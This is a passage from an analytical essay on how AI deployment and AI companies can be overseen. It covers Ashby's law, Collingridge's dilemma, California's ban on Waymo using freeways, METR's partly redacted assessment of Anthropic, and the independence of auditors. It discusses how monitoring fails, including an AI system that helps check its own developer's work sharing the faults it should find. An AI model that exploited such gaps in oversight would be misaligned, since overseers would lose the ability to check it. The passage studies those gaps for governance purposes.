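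People check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result, as Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in a 1996 experiment. Bodkin and colleagues want to use this in AI companies through "comprehension audits". An independent auditor would pick an important piece of research, and the people responsible would have to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. A few audits might make everyone more careful, because nobody would know whose work would be audited next. But no AI company is known to have tried this, and a company that adopted it alone would probably fall behind its rivals. Even a team that fully understood its own work might not know how it affects anyone else's.

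### Ashby's law

The *law of requisite variety* (1956), formulated by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, gives a general reason why oversight fails. A controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, where each disturbance calls for its own response, a controller with *R* responses to *D* disturbances can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D* / *R*. Suppose a lending system can go wrong in twelve ways, and its overseer can only let it run or stop it. At least six different outcomes remain possible, although the overseer wants only one.

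Chin and colleagues use Ashby's law as part of a broader account of control, which they define as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. Besides variety, control requires a working loop in which someone senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. The goals of the system's parts must also fit the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a controller could do from what it will actually do. Each of the seven people at Starbucks Korea could have objected to the promotion, but none did.

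Chin and colleagues think humanity has no deliberately designed control loop, because its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions. But they give the ban on CFCs as one example of such a loop working.

People can control a system as a whole without controlling every part. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd with a dog, who can move a flock without directing each sheep. In the town, a regulator could tell every bank to value houses at their average price over the past three years instead of last month's price. If each 1 percent fall in prices then caused a further fall of 0.5 percent instead of 0.8, the total fall would be 5 / (1 − 0.5) = 10 percent instead of 25. The regulator wouldn't need to review individual files. But the rule wouldn't solve other problems, such as systems that all refuse the same honest applicants.

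Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for businesses' access to language models in late 2025. With so few suppliers, a regulator could reach most users through a handful of firms. But if those firms' models miss the same problem, most users will miss it too, and few lenders will decide differently.

### Acting early or acting late

Even a regulator with good tools has to decide when to use them. Collingridge's dilemma, set out in *The Social Control of Technology*, is that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects.

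Lock-in makes a technology harder to steer as more people adopt it. People also learn about some of its effects late, because those effects appear only once it has many users. For example, one bank with a cautious system can't cause a slump by itself.

The European Union's delay illustrates the dilemma. Lawmakers had a good reason to wait, because companies can't easily comply with standards that don't exist. But banks and employers can keep adopting AI for another sixteen months, and the rules will then have to fit whatever they have built.

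Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they can correct cheaply if the choice turns out to be wrong, and to keep alternatives available, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve this problem. It is debatable whether AI is such a technology. Héder argues that digital machines are especially prone to lock-in because copying them costs almost nothing, so they can spread before anyone understands their effects. But a company can update or withdraw its software everywhere overnight, which nobody could do with a railway gauge.

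The parts of a system that are hard to restore are often its skilled people. The payments company Klarna sharply slowed its hiring and reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases. Chin and colleagues recount that Klarna's chief executive admitted cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire people. Klarna could do this because plenty of people still knew how to answer customers' questions. If every company had made the same choice ten years earlier, Klarna might have had to train new agents from scratch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegating work to AI isn't the same as losing power, since people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

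### A taxi fleet and an AI company

Two cases from November 2026 show how much the conditions for oversight vary. On 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A driver filmed another Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that the department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions.

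Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It was the company's second such pause of the year. The cars kept running on city streets.

Several things made this easy. Waymo needs permits to operate, so the department only had to change them. The company controls its whole fleet and could take every car off the freeways at once. The department also had an option between doing nothing and banning the cars, the kind of range of responses that Ashby argued a regulator needs. And because the cars drive on public roads, other people can see what they do.

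The decision is open to dispute. Waymo says the construction-zone incident caused no collisions or injuries. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that also holds on freeways, the ban could cause some injuries, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. But a lower average crash rate doesn't make it acceptable for a car to keep driving into places where people are working on foot.

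Regulators still depend partly on what companies tell them. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits and said the company hadn't at first shown it the full video. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators.

Waymo's fleet is also only one system, although a large one. A fleet that never entered a construction zone could still offer enough cheap rides to congest a city's streets, just as the Katy Freeway's new lanes attracted enough traffic to congest it again. A regulator who looked only at each company's safety record wouldn't anticipate this congestion.

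METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had the harder task of finding out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. When it included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4 times.

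In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they had found most informative, so the public can't check it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

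This is much better than taking a company's word, because outsiders saw the evidence. Anthropic also has a serious reason for confidentiality, since publishing its methods could intensify the race that worries people. But evidence can stay confidential without being limited to reviewers the company invites. Bank examiners routinely read secret documents, and they can order a bank to change what it does. METR had no such power. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and it was up to Anthropic to decide how to respond.

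On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

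### What overseers of the whole would need

To prevent the slump in the town, someone would need figures from every bank and a view on how large a fall is too large. They would also need a rule they could impose on all the banks, and enough independence to impose it when the banks objected. The recent cases meet these requirements to very different degrees.

| | California and Waymo | METR and Anthropic | The White House accord |
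|---|---|---|---|
| Sight of the whole | One fleet, on public roads | One company, from inside | One company at a time |
| A standard | Public safety | Partly Anthropic's own thresholds | Minimum standards due in January |
| Power to change course | Permits | None | Voluntary commitments |
| Independence | A state agency that relies partly on company data | No payment, but access by agreement | Auditors hired by the companies |

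Determinists who stress competition should expect overseers to struggle to see AI deployment as a whole, because information that helps an overseer can also help a rival. Anthropic gave almost exactly this reason for its redactions. A public body could reduce the problem by collecting data from every company and keeping it confidential. Constructivists would also ask who decides what to record. Chin and colleagues imagine a bus company that uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut. Elderly passengers seldom use the app, so their journeys hardly appear in the data and the company cuts the routes they need.

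A standard is necessary because measurements alone don't show when to act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of how far AI has automated their research, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither has proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits. But one researcher in a survey they cite said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. Constructivists would treat a standard as a settlement between groups, and would want bank customers and construction workers to have a say in it. A determinist would predict that companies and governments will choose whatever is easy to count and doesn't slow them down, much as the software company counted its pull requests.

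Determinists have their strongest case on the power to change course. The boards in Critch's story gave up their check-ins because each feared falling behind, and a regulator in a single country may have the same fear. California could act alone because Waymo wanted to keep operating there and couldn't serve the state from elsewhere. An AI company can move its research more easily, so limits on research would probably need agreement among several governments. Constructivists can reply that governments did agree on limits for CFCs and, after 2008, on rules for banks. International rules now require the most important banks to hold more capital, in steps that rise with their importance. Regulators keep the top step empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. Chin and colleagues suggest that AI companies' obligations could similarly grow with their importance.

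An auditor's independence depends first on how it is paid. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year. In 2002 Congress created a public board to supervise auditors and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. No such board will supervise the auditors that AI companies hire this month unless the government creates one.

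An overseer can also depend on an AI system to understand it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 percent of surveyed developers had used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide the review. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of code was one reason. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR did accept free use of AI, mostly to analyse data. An AI system that helps check its own developer's work may share the faults it should find. The reviews can still be useful, and an overseer who refused all help from AI might be far too slow.

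Determinists would expect this dependence to deepen, since any institution that kept people trained to work without AI would pay for skills it rarely used. Constructivists can point out that some institutions do pay for such skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant use of the autopilot was making pilots worse at taking over when the autopilot failed.
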